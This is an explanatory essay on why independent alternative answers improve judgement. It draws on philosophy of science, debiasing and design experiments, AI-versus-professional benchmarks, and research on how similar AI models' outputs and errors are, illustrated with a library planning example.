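People are most likely to dispute the condition that alternative answers be independent. A critic who has read an answer can target its weak points, unlike someone who answers the question without seeing that answer. But the critic usually starts from the answer's interpretation of the question, and so may miss the same things. It makes sense, then, to collect independent answers before criticism. Answers from several AI systems may be less independent than they look if the systems are similar.

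### Hearing from people who believe the rival

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that students should hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them", not only from their own teachers, who attach refutations. Believers make the strongest case they can, and a student who has never faced that case doesn't know how well their own opinion would hold up against it. Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the arguments were on one side.

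Mill also said that if an important truth has no opponents, people should imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. Imagined opponents are probably a weaker test than real ones. In an experiment published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate, and the sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking.

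An AI system instructed to defend Answer B is in the position of a devil's advocate. It is unclear how much this matters when people only read the text. Belief itself may matter less than the knowledge and effort that usually come with it, in which case a well-informed AI defence could be almost as useful as one from a person who believes in the answer. But someone who has run library events for ten years might still mention things that a chatbot would not, such as which events brought people back the following week.

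The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin worried about people's attachment to their own ideas. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), he compared a scientist with a new theory to a parent. As the scientist grows fond of the theory, he begins to look for facts that suit it and neglect the rest. Chamberlin's remedy was to consider several hypotheses from the start, so that no single one could become the favourite.

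Chamberlin also thought that several hypotheses could be right at once. Rivers, glaciers and movements of the earth's crust might each have helped to form the basins of the Great Lakes, and a geologist with one favourite cause would stop looking after finding evidence for it. Similarly, shorter hours could explain most of the library's lost visits and poor publicity a few of them, so the question is how much each contributed. Chamberlin admitted that his method could make people indecisive. The librarian has a deadline, so at some point making a decision will be more useful than considering another hypothesis.

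### When every option on the list is bad

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described a limit of comparing rival explanations in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). The best available explanation may only be the best of a bad lot, though people often infer that it is true. To conclude that it is probably true, they also need a reason to think that the true explanation is among those they compared, and ranking them cannot provide that reason.

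The library calculation had this weakness, because it assumed that either A's or B's explanation was right. Suppose instead that the librarian gives each explanation 40 per cent and leaves 20 per cent for a cause nobody has mentioned, such as a change in the bus timetable, and that the figures would be 80 per cent likely under that cause. The evidence that raised A's explanation to 80 per cent then raises it only to 57 per cent.

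Peter Lipton replied to van Fraassen in *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993) that scientists need background theories to rank new ones, and that the rankings would be unreliable if those background theories were mostly false. So anyone who grants that scientists rank theories reliably must also grant that their background theories are mostly true. Scientists chose those theories by the same method, which suggests that the method often finds the truth.

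This is a good reply to someone who accepts the rankings but doubts the winners, but it is less helpful to the librarian. An experienced person who can rank library plans well probably knows enough to draw up a reasonable list, but most of the librarian's list came from an AI system. Being able to rank four plans doesn't show that any of them is good.

Lipton also pointed out that either a theory or its denial must be true, so the librarian could in principle compare "the hours caused the fall" with "something else caused it". But "something else" gives no definite prediction. The 80 per cent for the unknown cause was a guess, and nobody could estimate it much better without naming the cause.

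A more modest response is to accept the best explanation only if it is also satisfactory in its own right, a condition the philosopher Alan Musgrave had already proposed. The librarian would then compare the winner with the written requirements as well as with its rivals. People can also act on the best available plan without believing that it is right. The town might reasonably try evening opening at 57 per cent, especially if the trial is easy to reverse.

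In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argued from the history of science that capable researchers have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. Charles Darwin, for example, proposed that particles from all over the body collect in the reproductive organs and carry traits to the next generation. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Today's scientists may also be missing alternatives, which by definition they can't list.

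Some critics reply that science now has far more people and better instruments, so the failures of a few nineteenth-century biologists are a poor guide. Stanford has answered that peer review and large research grants may have made scientists more conservative about unusual ideas. The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty argues instead that an unknown theory may replace much of the present one and still keep the parts that scientists have good reason to believe. The dispute remains unsettled for fundamental physics, but Stanford's argument is mainly about remote subjects where experience gives little idea of the possibilities. Library managers have seen visits fall for many reasons, so their list of possible causes is much less likely to omit the true one. They can easily check for omissions by asking someone who has not seen the list to suggest causes.

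### Experiments on considering alternatives

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments with 150 students that tested whether considering alternatives changes people's judgements. In one, students with strong views about the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. People usually find the study that agrees with them more convincing. Telling students to be as objective as possible made no real difference, but the bias largely disappeared when they asked themselves whether they would have judged the same study in the same way if its results had supported the other side.

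The instruction to be unbiased probably failed because the students already thought they were being fair. The other instruction gave them something specific to do. A librarian could apply it to Answer A by asking whether two years of visitor figures would seem like enough evidence if they supported Answer B.

Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, asked whether people need to consider the exact opposite or whether any alternative will do. They relied on a finding from many earlier experiments that people who explain how something could happen come to think it more likely. In their third study, 115 baseball followers read about the seven teams in a division. Most then explained how the Montreal Expos might come first, and some went on to explain how another team might. The last column shows their average estimate of the Expos' chances.

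| First explanation | Second explanation | Expos' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46% |
| Expos | None | 69% |
| Expos | St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos | Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos | A team of their choice | 45% |
| Expos | Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Cardinals and the Cubs were plausible winners. The Marlins were in their first season, and almost everyone expected them to finish last. Explaining how a plausible rival could win removed most or all of the bias, while explaining how the Marlins could win made no significant difference. This is direct evidence that considering an implausible alternative doesn't reduce the bias, at least for forecasts.

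People who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs also ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, though nobody had asked them to consider the Phillies. Thinking about one serious rival seems to have reminded them that there were others. The Cardinals and the Cubs themselves rose little or not at all in the rankings.

The first study used a less familiar question, whether people who take risks make better firefighters. Hirt and Markman gave 307 students information about two firefighters, arranged so that it showed no link between taking risks and doing the job well. The students rated the link on a 13-point scale, where 7 meant none. Those who had explained why risk-takers might do better gave an average of 10.1, and those who had explained why they might do worse gave 5.9. Students who explained two different possibilities gave averages between 8.2 and 8.9, close to the 8.2 of those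 who explained nothing. Considering an alternative was an improvement, but it only brought students back to their ordinary opinion, which was still above the correct rating of 7.

The second study suggests that an alternative need not differ greatly in substance to reduce overconfidence. Among 548 students who read about two school football teams, some explained a convincing win for one team and then a narrow win for the same team. Their forecasts became about as balanced as those of students who had explained a win for each side, perhaps because people have to undo their first explanation to build the second, which a paraphrase wouldn't require. But a larger share of what they remembered still favoured the team whose wins they had explained, compared with students who had explained nothing. For the librarian, a second events plan might weaken an attachment to Answer B, but it would not draw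 attention to the opening hours.

Motivation may also help. Hirt and Markman cite an experiment by Schuette and Fazio in which people judged evidence more fairly when they expected to have to justify their judgements and have them compared with those of experts.

### Judging and making designs

In *Getting the right design and the design right*, Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues (2006) found a similar effect with interface designs. They showed people either one design or three that did the same job in different styles. People rated a design significantly higher, and criticised it less, when they saw it alone than when they saw it as one of three.

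Courtesy may explain part of this, since criticising the only design can feel like criticising the person who made it. People who see three designs can also compare them. Tohidi and colleagues think people rate designs more accurately when they see several, which is plausible, though a lower rating is not necessarily more accurate. Seeing alternatives did not make people good at suggesting improvements. The librarian may likewise see what is wrong with Answer A by comparing it with Answer E, but still not know how to fix it.

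Alternatives can also help the people who produce the work. In *Parallel prototyping leads to better design results, more divergence, and increased self-efficacy*, Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010) had 33 novice designers make web advertisements for a magazine. Each designer made five prototypes, received criticism of each, and then made a final advertisement. One group received criticism after every prototype. The other made three prototypes before receiving criticism of them, then made two more and received criticism of both.

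When the researchers ran the final advertisements online, those by people who had received criticism on several prototypes at once attracted 445 clicks per million showings, compared with 398 for those by people who had received it after every prototype. Experts also rated the first set of advertisements higher, and independent raters found the prototypes behind them more varied. The difference in clicks is modest. Extra practice cannot explain it, because both groups made the same number of prototypes and received the same amount of criticism. Dow and colleagues suggest that people who get criticism after every attempt tend to keep refining one idea, while people who get it on several at once can compare the comments and work out which features caused the problem.

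The same could happen when someone asks a chatbot for a library plan and then spends an hour asking it to improve that plan. They may end up with a polished version of Answer B. Asking for several plans before improving any of them would be closer to what the more successful designers did, provided the plans really differ.

### When asking for alternatives backfires

Considering more alternatives can make judgment worse. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened than it really was. They asked people to list either two or ten thoughts about how an event might have turned out otherwise. Those who listed two showed no significant bias, but those who listed ten found the task difficult, and their bias increased. They apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few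 other ways things could have gone.

In a follow-up by Sanna and Schwarz, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people had to think of either four or twelve ways that the 2000 US presidential election, or a college football game, could have gone the other way. Thinking of twelve again increased the bias, unless people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, in which case the bias tended to fall. So the number of thoughts mattered because twelve were hard to produce, and the effect on the bias depended on what people concluded from that difficulty.

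These studies concern past events, so applying them to counterarguments against a plan is a small extrapolation. One precaution is to ask the councillors for two serious objections to Answer A rather than ten. If they try for ten and get stuck at six, the reason may be that they know too little about libraries.

AI systems could change this effect, because a chatbot can list ten objections in seconds and the reader feels no difficulty. That might prevent the backfire. It might also cause the opposite mistake if the reader takes a long, easily produced list as evidence that the plan is weak, even though most of the objections could be feeble.

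### Setting AI work beside a professional's

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares each piece of AI work with a professional's work on the same project. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each project includes a brief, any files needed for the work, and the professional's finished product. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

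An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Three evaluators separately compare its work with the professional's and judge whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the main score is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project. These often failed, especially in design, because work could satisfy every item and still fall below a professional standard. Comparing the work with the professional's version made such failures easier to see without listing them in advance. It also gave evaluators a fixed standard that, unlike a ranking of AI systems, doesn't fall when all the systems are poor.

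In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 16.1 per cent, according to *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind the test. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The evaluators in the original study agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but two people who each passed 2.5 per cent of the work at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time, so the figure is weak evidence of how well they judged. Better evidence comes from comparisons of two AI systems' work, in which evaluators could choose either one or a tie. They agreed in 56.9 per cent of these cases, against 33 per cent by chance, and chose opposite systems in only 5.9 per cent.

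The researchers also tried AI judges in place of people. The Decoder reports that the AI judges ranked the systems correctly but scored them far too generously. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human evaluators did, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. A client could have relied on them to identify the best system, but not to decide whether to replace a freelancer with it.

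Comparison with a professional's work is a demanding test, but two things could lower the AI's score. Evaluators know which version is the professional's, and the professional also supplied the brief, which may therefore suit the human version better. However, the test leaves out work that involves talking to a client and work whose quality can be judged only later. Advice to the library falls into the second group, so a score of 41.3 per cent is weak evidence of how often an AI system's plan would match Answer E.

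What an answer is compared with also affects the result. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and compared their work with the standard the group expects of its employees. None of the six, including Fable 5.2, met that standard. A client who has bought a single piece of work may accept something an employer would send back.

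## How similar AI-generated answers are to one another

A librarian in another town had to find time to write Answer E, whereas five AI systems could each write a plan within a minute. But those plans would be alternatives only if they differed in substance, and several studies have found that different systems often give similar answers. Researchers disagree about how similar the answers are, mostly because they disagree about what to compare them with.

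### How researchers measure similarity

Most studies use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then compare two lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two lists. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have almost nothing in common.

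The main weakness of embeddings is that a high similarity score can mean that two answers share an idea, or only that they share a topic and a format. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but suppose each had only two, one for how much a text is about opening hours and one for how much it is about events. If Answer A is (4, 1) and Answer B is (1, 4), their similarity is 8/17, or 0.47. Adding a third number for how much the text is about libraries, with a value of 6 for both answers, raises the similarity to 44/53, or 0.83, although the answers still recommend different things.

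Counting ideas avoids this problem. A person or an AI model reads each answer, labels its main idea and counts the labels. Because a plain count gives an idea that appears once the same weight as one that appears ninety times, researchers often report an effective number of ideas:

effective number = e^(−Σ p ln p)

Here *p* is the share of answers that express each idea. If half the answers recommend longer hours and half recommend events, the effective number is 2. If nine in ten recommend longer hours and the rest recommend events, it is about 1.4. The labelling is the weak point because the count depends on which answers the labeller groups together. Answers A and E, for example, both extend the evening hours and could be labelled as one idea or two.

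If the questions have an answer key, researchers can also check how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Two models that are both right will always agree, so shared mistakes are better evidence of whether they reach answers in similar ways. But researchers can't use this measure on the library question, which has no key.

Like the agreement rates discussed earlier, these figures need a baseline. Researchers might compare AI answers with random guesses, unrelated texts, answers that express different ideas, or what people write. A figure that looks alarming against one baseline can look ordinary against another.

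### The Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, chosen from 26,070 that people had typed into a chatbot. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allowed plenty of randomness. The main results cover 25 of the models. For 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

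Some answers shared whole phrases. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 both told customers to elevate their phones with something sleek and bold. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues also pooled all the answers to each request and picked out the 50 most alike, which came from about eight models on average.

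Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When plotted, the answers from 25 models formed just two clusters, a large one around the metaphor of time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

The baseline was pairs of answers to different requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Next to that, 0.8 looks very high.

### A harder baseline

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too easy to beat. A blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen in the air will have a low similarity whoever writes them. A fairer comparison is between two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief.

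Schaeffer and colleagues obtained many of the original answers and used two methods to identify pairs of answers with different ideas. When software grouped the answers by their embeddings, pairs from different groups had a median cosine similarity of 0.72, and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. When an AI model read the answers and labelled their ideas, pairs with different ideas had a median of 0.70, and 20 per cent scored above 0.8. So a score of 0.8 does not show that two answers share an idea. Given one pair with the same idea and one with different ideas, cosine similarity would typically be higher for the same-idea pair only about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

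Part of the original effect remains. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 per cent of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, which is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The harder baseline may be too hard. It consists of AI answers, so a way of writing shared by all the models would raise the baseline and hide some of the similarity. Answers from people to the same requests would show whether it is too hard, but neither team has them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three requests but did not use the submissions because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

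They also repeated the test with metaphors about time, using 15 mostly newer models that wrote 50 answers each. An AI model then labelled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. "River" appeared in 80.5 per cent of them, "sculptor" in 18.4 per cent and "weaver" in 13.6 per cent, and many other comparisons appeared less often. (The figures add up to more than 100 because some answers offered several metaphors.) In the original answers they had obtained, "river" appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent, so the original description of two clusters was wrong.

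Even after the correction, the models hardly look varied. Most of the long tail came from a few models that tended to reply with a list of metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85 per cent used the river, and the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but their stronger point is that time was an unusually favourable example. They tested twelve topics, and the table shows six, with 100 answers per topic in each of two samples.

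| Topic of the metaphor | Share of answers with the commonest idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 72% | 1.6 |
| Time | 68% | 1.6 |
| Travel | 42% | 3.0 |
| Friendship | 36% | 2.8 |
| Food | 24% | 4.3 |
| Nature | 23% | 4.9 |

Even with metaphors for time, it is hard to know how worrying the similarity between AI-generated answers is. The river is one of the oldest of these metaphors, and people might choose it nearly as often as it appears in AI answers.

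The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues conclude that developers need to change how they train models, partly because similarity scores stayed high under a setting meant to make answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one setting is little evidence that other simple methods, such as rewording the request, would fail, and that the original paper gave no evidence that a change in training would help.

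Asking a second model seems to give the librarian more variety than asking the first one again. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of about 0.81 across the twelve topics. Their other figures imply an average of about 0.65 for two answers from different models. Some of that variety must be stylistic, however, since some models wrote lists and others wrote a single sentence.

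### Comparing models with people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests. The tests asked them to list unusual uses for things such as a fork or a hammer, to write a chain of words in which each followed from the last, and to name ten nouns as unrelated to one another as possible. Wenger and Kenett chose tests with short answers so that a model's habits of phrasing would not make its ideas look more alike than they were.

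Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, or slightly more so, but they were much more like one another than people's answers were. Including several models from the same company might inflate this difference, so the statistical tests used only seven models, each from a different developer, and the difference remained. The study has since appeared in a journal as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026).

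This is the best evidence here that models are less varied than people, because it compares them with people who did the same task. But the study tested only seven models, and newer ones have since overtaken all of them. Some of the 102 people, whom Wenger and Kenett recruited online, may have used chatbots, although that would have made the human answers more alike and the difference smaller. Thinking of uses for a fork is also very different from advising a library. Librarians with the same training might agree with one another much more than 102 strangers do about uses for a fork.

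### Sharing the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. On a set of tests run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked a wrong option at random. On a second set, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 349 models answered questions that mostly had ten options. There, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

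Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or were built on the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues' estimates for the Stanford tests imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. An AI judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will mark that mistake as correct.

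The random baseline assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true of a well-written question. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70 per cent of errors and the other two attract 15 per cent each. When two unrelated models were both wrong, they would choose the same option 54 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), not far below the 60 per cent that Kim and colleagues observed. Tempting options might also help to explain why accurate models share more errors. These models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors may be mostly on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

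*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) tested how much the baseline matters. Its new baseline accounted for some questions being harder than others and some wrong options being more tempting. Nikhil Garg was an author of both papers.

Unrelated models agree more often when questions vary in difficulty. If two such models each get 70 per cent of questions right, and all the questions are equally hard, both will be right on 49 per cent of questions and both wrong on 9 per cent, so their results will match on 58 per cent. But if each model gets 95 per cent of the easy half right and 45 per cent of the hard half, their results will match on about 70 per cent. An analyst who ignored difficulty would take the extra matches as evidence that the models were related.

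When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared from both sets of tests, and some of it became slightly negative. This doesn't show that the models are independent, because the researchers estimated difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard, so adjusting for difficulty can hide the agreement that the blind spot causes.

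Jo and colleagues analysed forty simple programs of one type that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The programs seemed independent when analysed alone, because any case they all got wrong counted as a hard case. When the researchers added other types of program that got some of those cases right, the forty looked alike. The same thing happened with OpenAI's models on the Stanford tests. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

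They could not say whether the models in the Stanford tests are independent. On the Hugging Face tests, which covered a wider range of developers, some similarity remained that was linked to who had built the models and could not be explained by their being good at the same subjects. They advise choosing a baseline for reasons that do not depend on the data, trying several reasonable ones, and explaining any differences between the results. They leave open which baseline would suit free-form text such as a library plan.

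If five AI systems all recommend reopening in the evenings, the question may be fairly easy and the answer obvious, or all five may have overlooked the same thing. Their agreement looks the same in both cases, so the librarian needs someone from outside the group, such as the colleague who wrote Answer E.

### Shared errors in forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for forecasting errors that AI models share. GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now outdated, gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. These errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models.

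The questions were settled between 2019 and 2025, so the models may have seen some of the outcomes during training. Spiro flagged the 27 per cent of questions on which all three models were almost certain and right. Leaving these out raised the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78.

Spiro's conclusion that the three models act as a single oracle with some noise is stronger than the evidence supports, because part of the correlation between their errors is built into the measure. Every forecaster's error on a question contains the same outcome. Suppose 40 per cent of questions turn out yes, and two people who know nothing pick numbers independently, averaging 40 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcomes have a variance of 0.24 and each person's guesses have a variance of 0.04, so their errors will correlate at 0.24/0.28, or 0.86. Spiro cites earlier work that puts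 the correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is fair only if that work used similar questions and the same calculation.

The study also tested whether the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus. For 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards those the models would have given. They also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, he found no significant influence from the models. This is weak evidence that nothing spread, since the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. The Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than these models and had little reason to copy them. Whether AI makes ordinary users' ideas more alike is a separate question, which experiments can test more directly.

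Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters were overconfident about much the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87, which fits the idea that the models learned their errors from people. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. With only five topics, both correlations could easily be due to chance, and the change between them was not statistically significant.

### Why the answers might be alike

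The most common explanation is that developers train their models on much the same text. Wenger said in an interview for *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) that most models learn from roughly the same internet data, and that earlier research had found that models trained on the same data tend to have similar properties. The shared human errors in Spiro's forecasts fit this explanation. So does Kim and colleagues' finding that models from one company make more of the same mistakes, though such models usually have more in common than their data. None of these studies trained models on different data to see whether their answers would diverge.

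Preference training, such as RLHF, has better experimental support. Schaeffer and colleagues cite 2024 work by Robert Kirk and others, which found that RLHF made a model's answers less varied than ordinary training on examples did. This explains why one model repeats itself, but not why two companies' models would give the same answer, unless the raters at both companies like the same things. They may well, given how consistently voters reward length and citations. Wenger and Kenett could not test this explanation because all their models had already had such training.

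A third possible cause is synthetic data, meaning text written by AI systems that ends up in the training data of later ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest it as one reason why Chinese and American models resemble each other, but they did not test it and say the causes remain unclear. Synthetic data might also help explain a case found by Kim and colleagues, in which a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Such a close match almost certainly means that the models have something in common, but it could be data, software or the model itself. Outsiders can rarely find out which, because most companies keep the details of their training secret.

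Some of the similarity may have nothing to do with the models' training. Most people would also complete the phrase "as busy as a" with the same word.

### Prompting for variety

A user can change the request but not how the model was trained. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. In another, they told it to work out what most models would write and then do something else. The table compares these two rewordings with the plain request, averaged over the twelve topics.

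| Measure | Plain request | Startling poet | Avoid the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference between answers (1 − cosine similarity) | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Commonest idea, as a share of answers the labeller could classify | 48% | 34% | 35% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Both rewordings made the answers more varied by the embedding measure and reduced the share of answers that gave the most common idea. The number of ideas rose slightly, but this could be chance. The labeller could not match 39 to 45 per cent of the answers to any common idea, compared with 20 per cent for the plain request. Those answers might contain dozens of rare new ideas or just odd phrasing, and the method does not show which. No one checked whether the answers were still good.

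A general request for creativity seems to do even less. When Wenger and Kenett told models to be bold and creative, the models' answers became only slightly more varied, and people's answers still varied more. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a benchmark in which a general instruction to be novel had much the same result.

Increasing a model's randomness is not a reliable way to make its answers less alike. According to Dolan, higher settings did make the answers in Wenger and Kenett's study more varied, but the models soon produced gibberish. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a method meant to allow more randomness without the gibberish. It reduced the number of near-identical answers, but 81 per cent of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.7.

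Asking for several answers at once looks more promising. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data on time, 132 of the 750 answers were lists, averaging between four and five metaphors each, although the request was for only one. Of the 37 different comparisons in the data, 26 appeared only in these lists. A model that nearly always gives "river" as its single metaphor can evidently produce others.

But the lists resembled one another. The sculptor appeared in 88 per cent of them and the pickpocket in 69 per cent, partly because three Gemini models wrote almost all of the lists. If two librarians each ask the same system for five plans, each may therefore get five different ideas, but the two sets may be mostly the same.

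The librarian could also ask for a plan that would work even if the shorter hours had nothing to do with the fall in visits. A model could meet a request for something "fresh" by rewording Answer A, but that would not properly meet this request. None of these studies tested such requests, so the librarian would still have to check whether the reply actually relies on a different explanation.

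## How a shared pool of options weakens selection and agreement

Someone with five answers to a question can pick the best one, or can count how many agree and become more confident in the common view. Both uses work best when the answers are independent, and less well when they come from a shared pool, a set of options that many people get from the same AI system or from systems that give similar answers.

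Suppose the librarian can get five plans by asking either the heads of five other libraries, who do not see one another's replies, or five AI systems. The AI plans may all depend on the idea that evening hours matter. They would then all be fairly good or all be poor, depending on whether that idea is right, so it would make little difference which one the librarian picks.

### Choosing the best of five

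A simple model shows how much the choice is worth. The quality of the plans varies with a standard deviation of σ (sigma). The correlation between the qualities of any two plans is ρ (rho), which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are equally good or bad in every case. The evaluator's impression of a plan is its quality plus noise, which has a standard deviation of τ (tau). If quality and noise both follow bell curves, picking the plan that looks best out of *n* improves on a random pick by an average of

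gain = mₙ × σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ √(σ²(1 − ρ) + τ²)

Here mₙ is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.564 for two draws, 1.163 for five and 1.539 for ten. The term σ²(1 − ρ) is the variance in quality that is particular to each plan. The rest of the variance raises or lowers all the plans together, so choosing among them gains nothing from it. The square root is the standard deviation of the differences the evaluator perceives, which combine real differences with noise.

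If σ and τ are both one point, the gain from five independent plans is 1.163 × 1/√2, or 0.82 points. If the plans have a correlation of 0.8, the gain falls to 1.163 × 0.2/√1.2, or 0.21 points. If a point is worth 2,000 visits a year, choosing carefully brings in about 1,600 extra visits when the plans are independent and 400 when they are correlated.

The gain falls for two reasons. The plans differ less, so choosing well makes less difference. The best plan also becomes harder to spot, because the evaluator's noise stays the same while the differences shrink. The gain in the last column of the table is 1.163 times the product of the two columns before it.

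| Correlation between plans (ρ) | Spread particular to each plan | How well impressions track it (correlation) | Gain from the apparent best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Asking for more plans from the same pool is a poor remedy. Two independent plans give a gain of 0.40. Matching that would take more than forty plans with a correlation of 0.8, and even a thousand of them would give only 0.59.

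The model is illustrative, since nobody has measured ρ for library plans. The cosine similarities discussed earlier cannot replace ρ, because two plans can use similar words and differ in quality. Still, similar ideas plausibly tend to be similar in quality. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (2010), Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich argue that two product ideas that meet a similar need, or do so in a similar way, are likely to be about equally good.

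However, similar options may still vary in quality as much as diverse ones, and selection depends on that variation. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas from business students with 200 from OpenAI's GPT-4. The AI ideas were more alike in content, but their quality varied about as much as that of the students' ideas, although noise in the ratings could have hidden part of a difference.

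### How well people pick the best idea

Setting τ equal to σ may overestimate people's skill. Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, asked students in groups of three to think of ways to improve teaching in a psychology department and then choose the best. Some groups worked together, while in others the members worked alone and Rietzschel combined their ideas afterwards. The groups whose members worked alone produced about 57 ideas each, compared with 27 for those that worked together, and about three times as many ideas that were above average in both originality and feasibility.

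The extra ideas did not lead to better choices. Across the 42 groups, the selected ideas were about as original and feasible as the average idea, so Rietzschel concluded that selection was not really better than chance. The number of good ideas a group had was almost unrelated to the originality of the ideas it chose (correlation 0.02). However, when asked for the best ideas, the students may have used another standard, such as how much an idea would help students, which neither score measured.

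Girotra and colleagues used measures closer to what a company would want. In their study, 44 students produced 443 product ideas, and groups ranked their own best ones. Separate panels then rated the ideas' business value and said how likely they were to buy the products. The groups' rankings correlated with the panels' ratings at less than 0.2. Rankings that students had made alone, before any discussion, were more accurate.

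In the model, a correlation of 0.2 between impressions and quality means that the noise in impressions is about five times the spread in quality. An evaluator with this much noise would gain only 0.23 points by choosing among five independent plans, and 0.05 points if the plans' quality were correlated at 0.8.

These students were judging their own ideas, which Girotra and colleagues suspect impaired their judgement. A librarian reading strangers' plans might do better. The University of Groningen's *People suck at recognizing creative ideas. Here's a way to overcome this* describes two experiments in which people chose from a pool of ideas. Those who chose intuitively picked ideas that were more creative and original than average, while those who deliberated did not. But the intuitive choices were no more useful than the deliberate ones, and usefulness matters most to the library.

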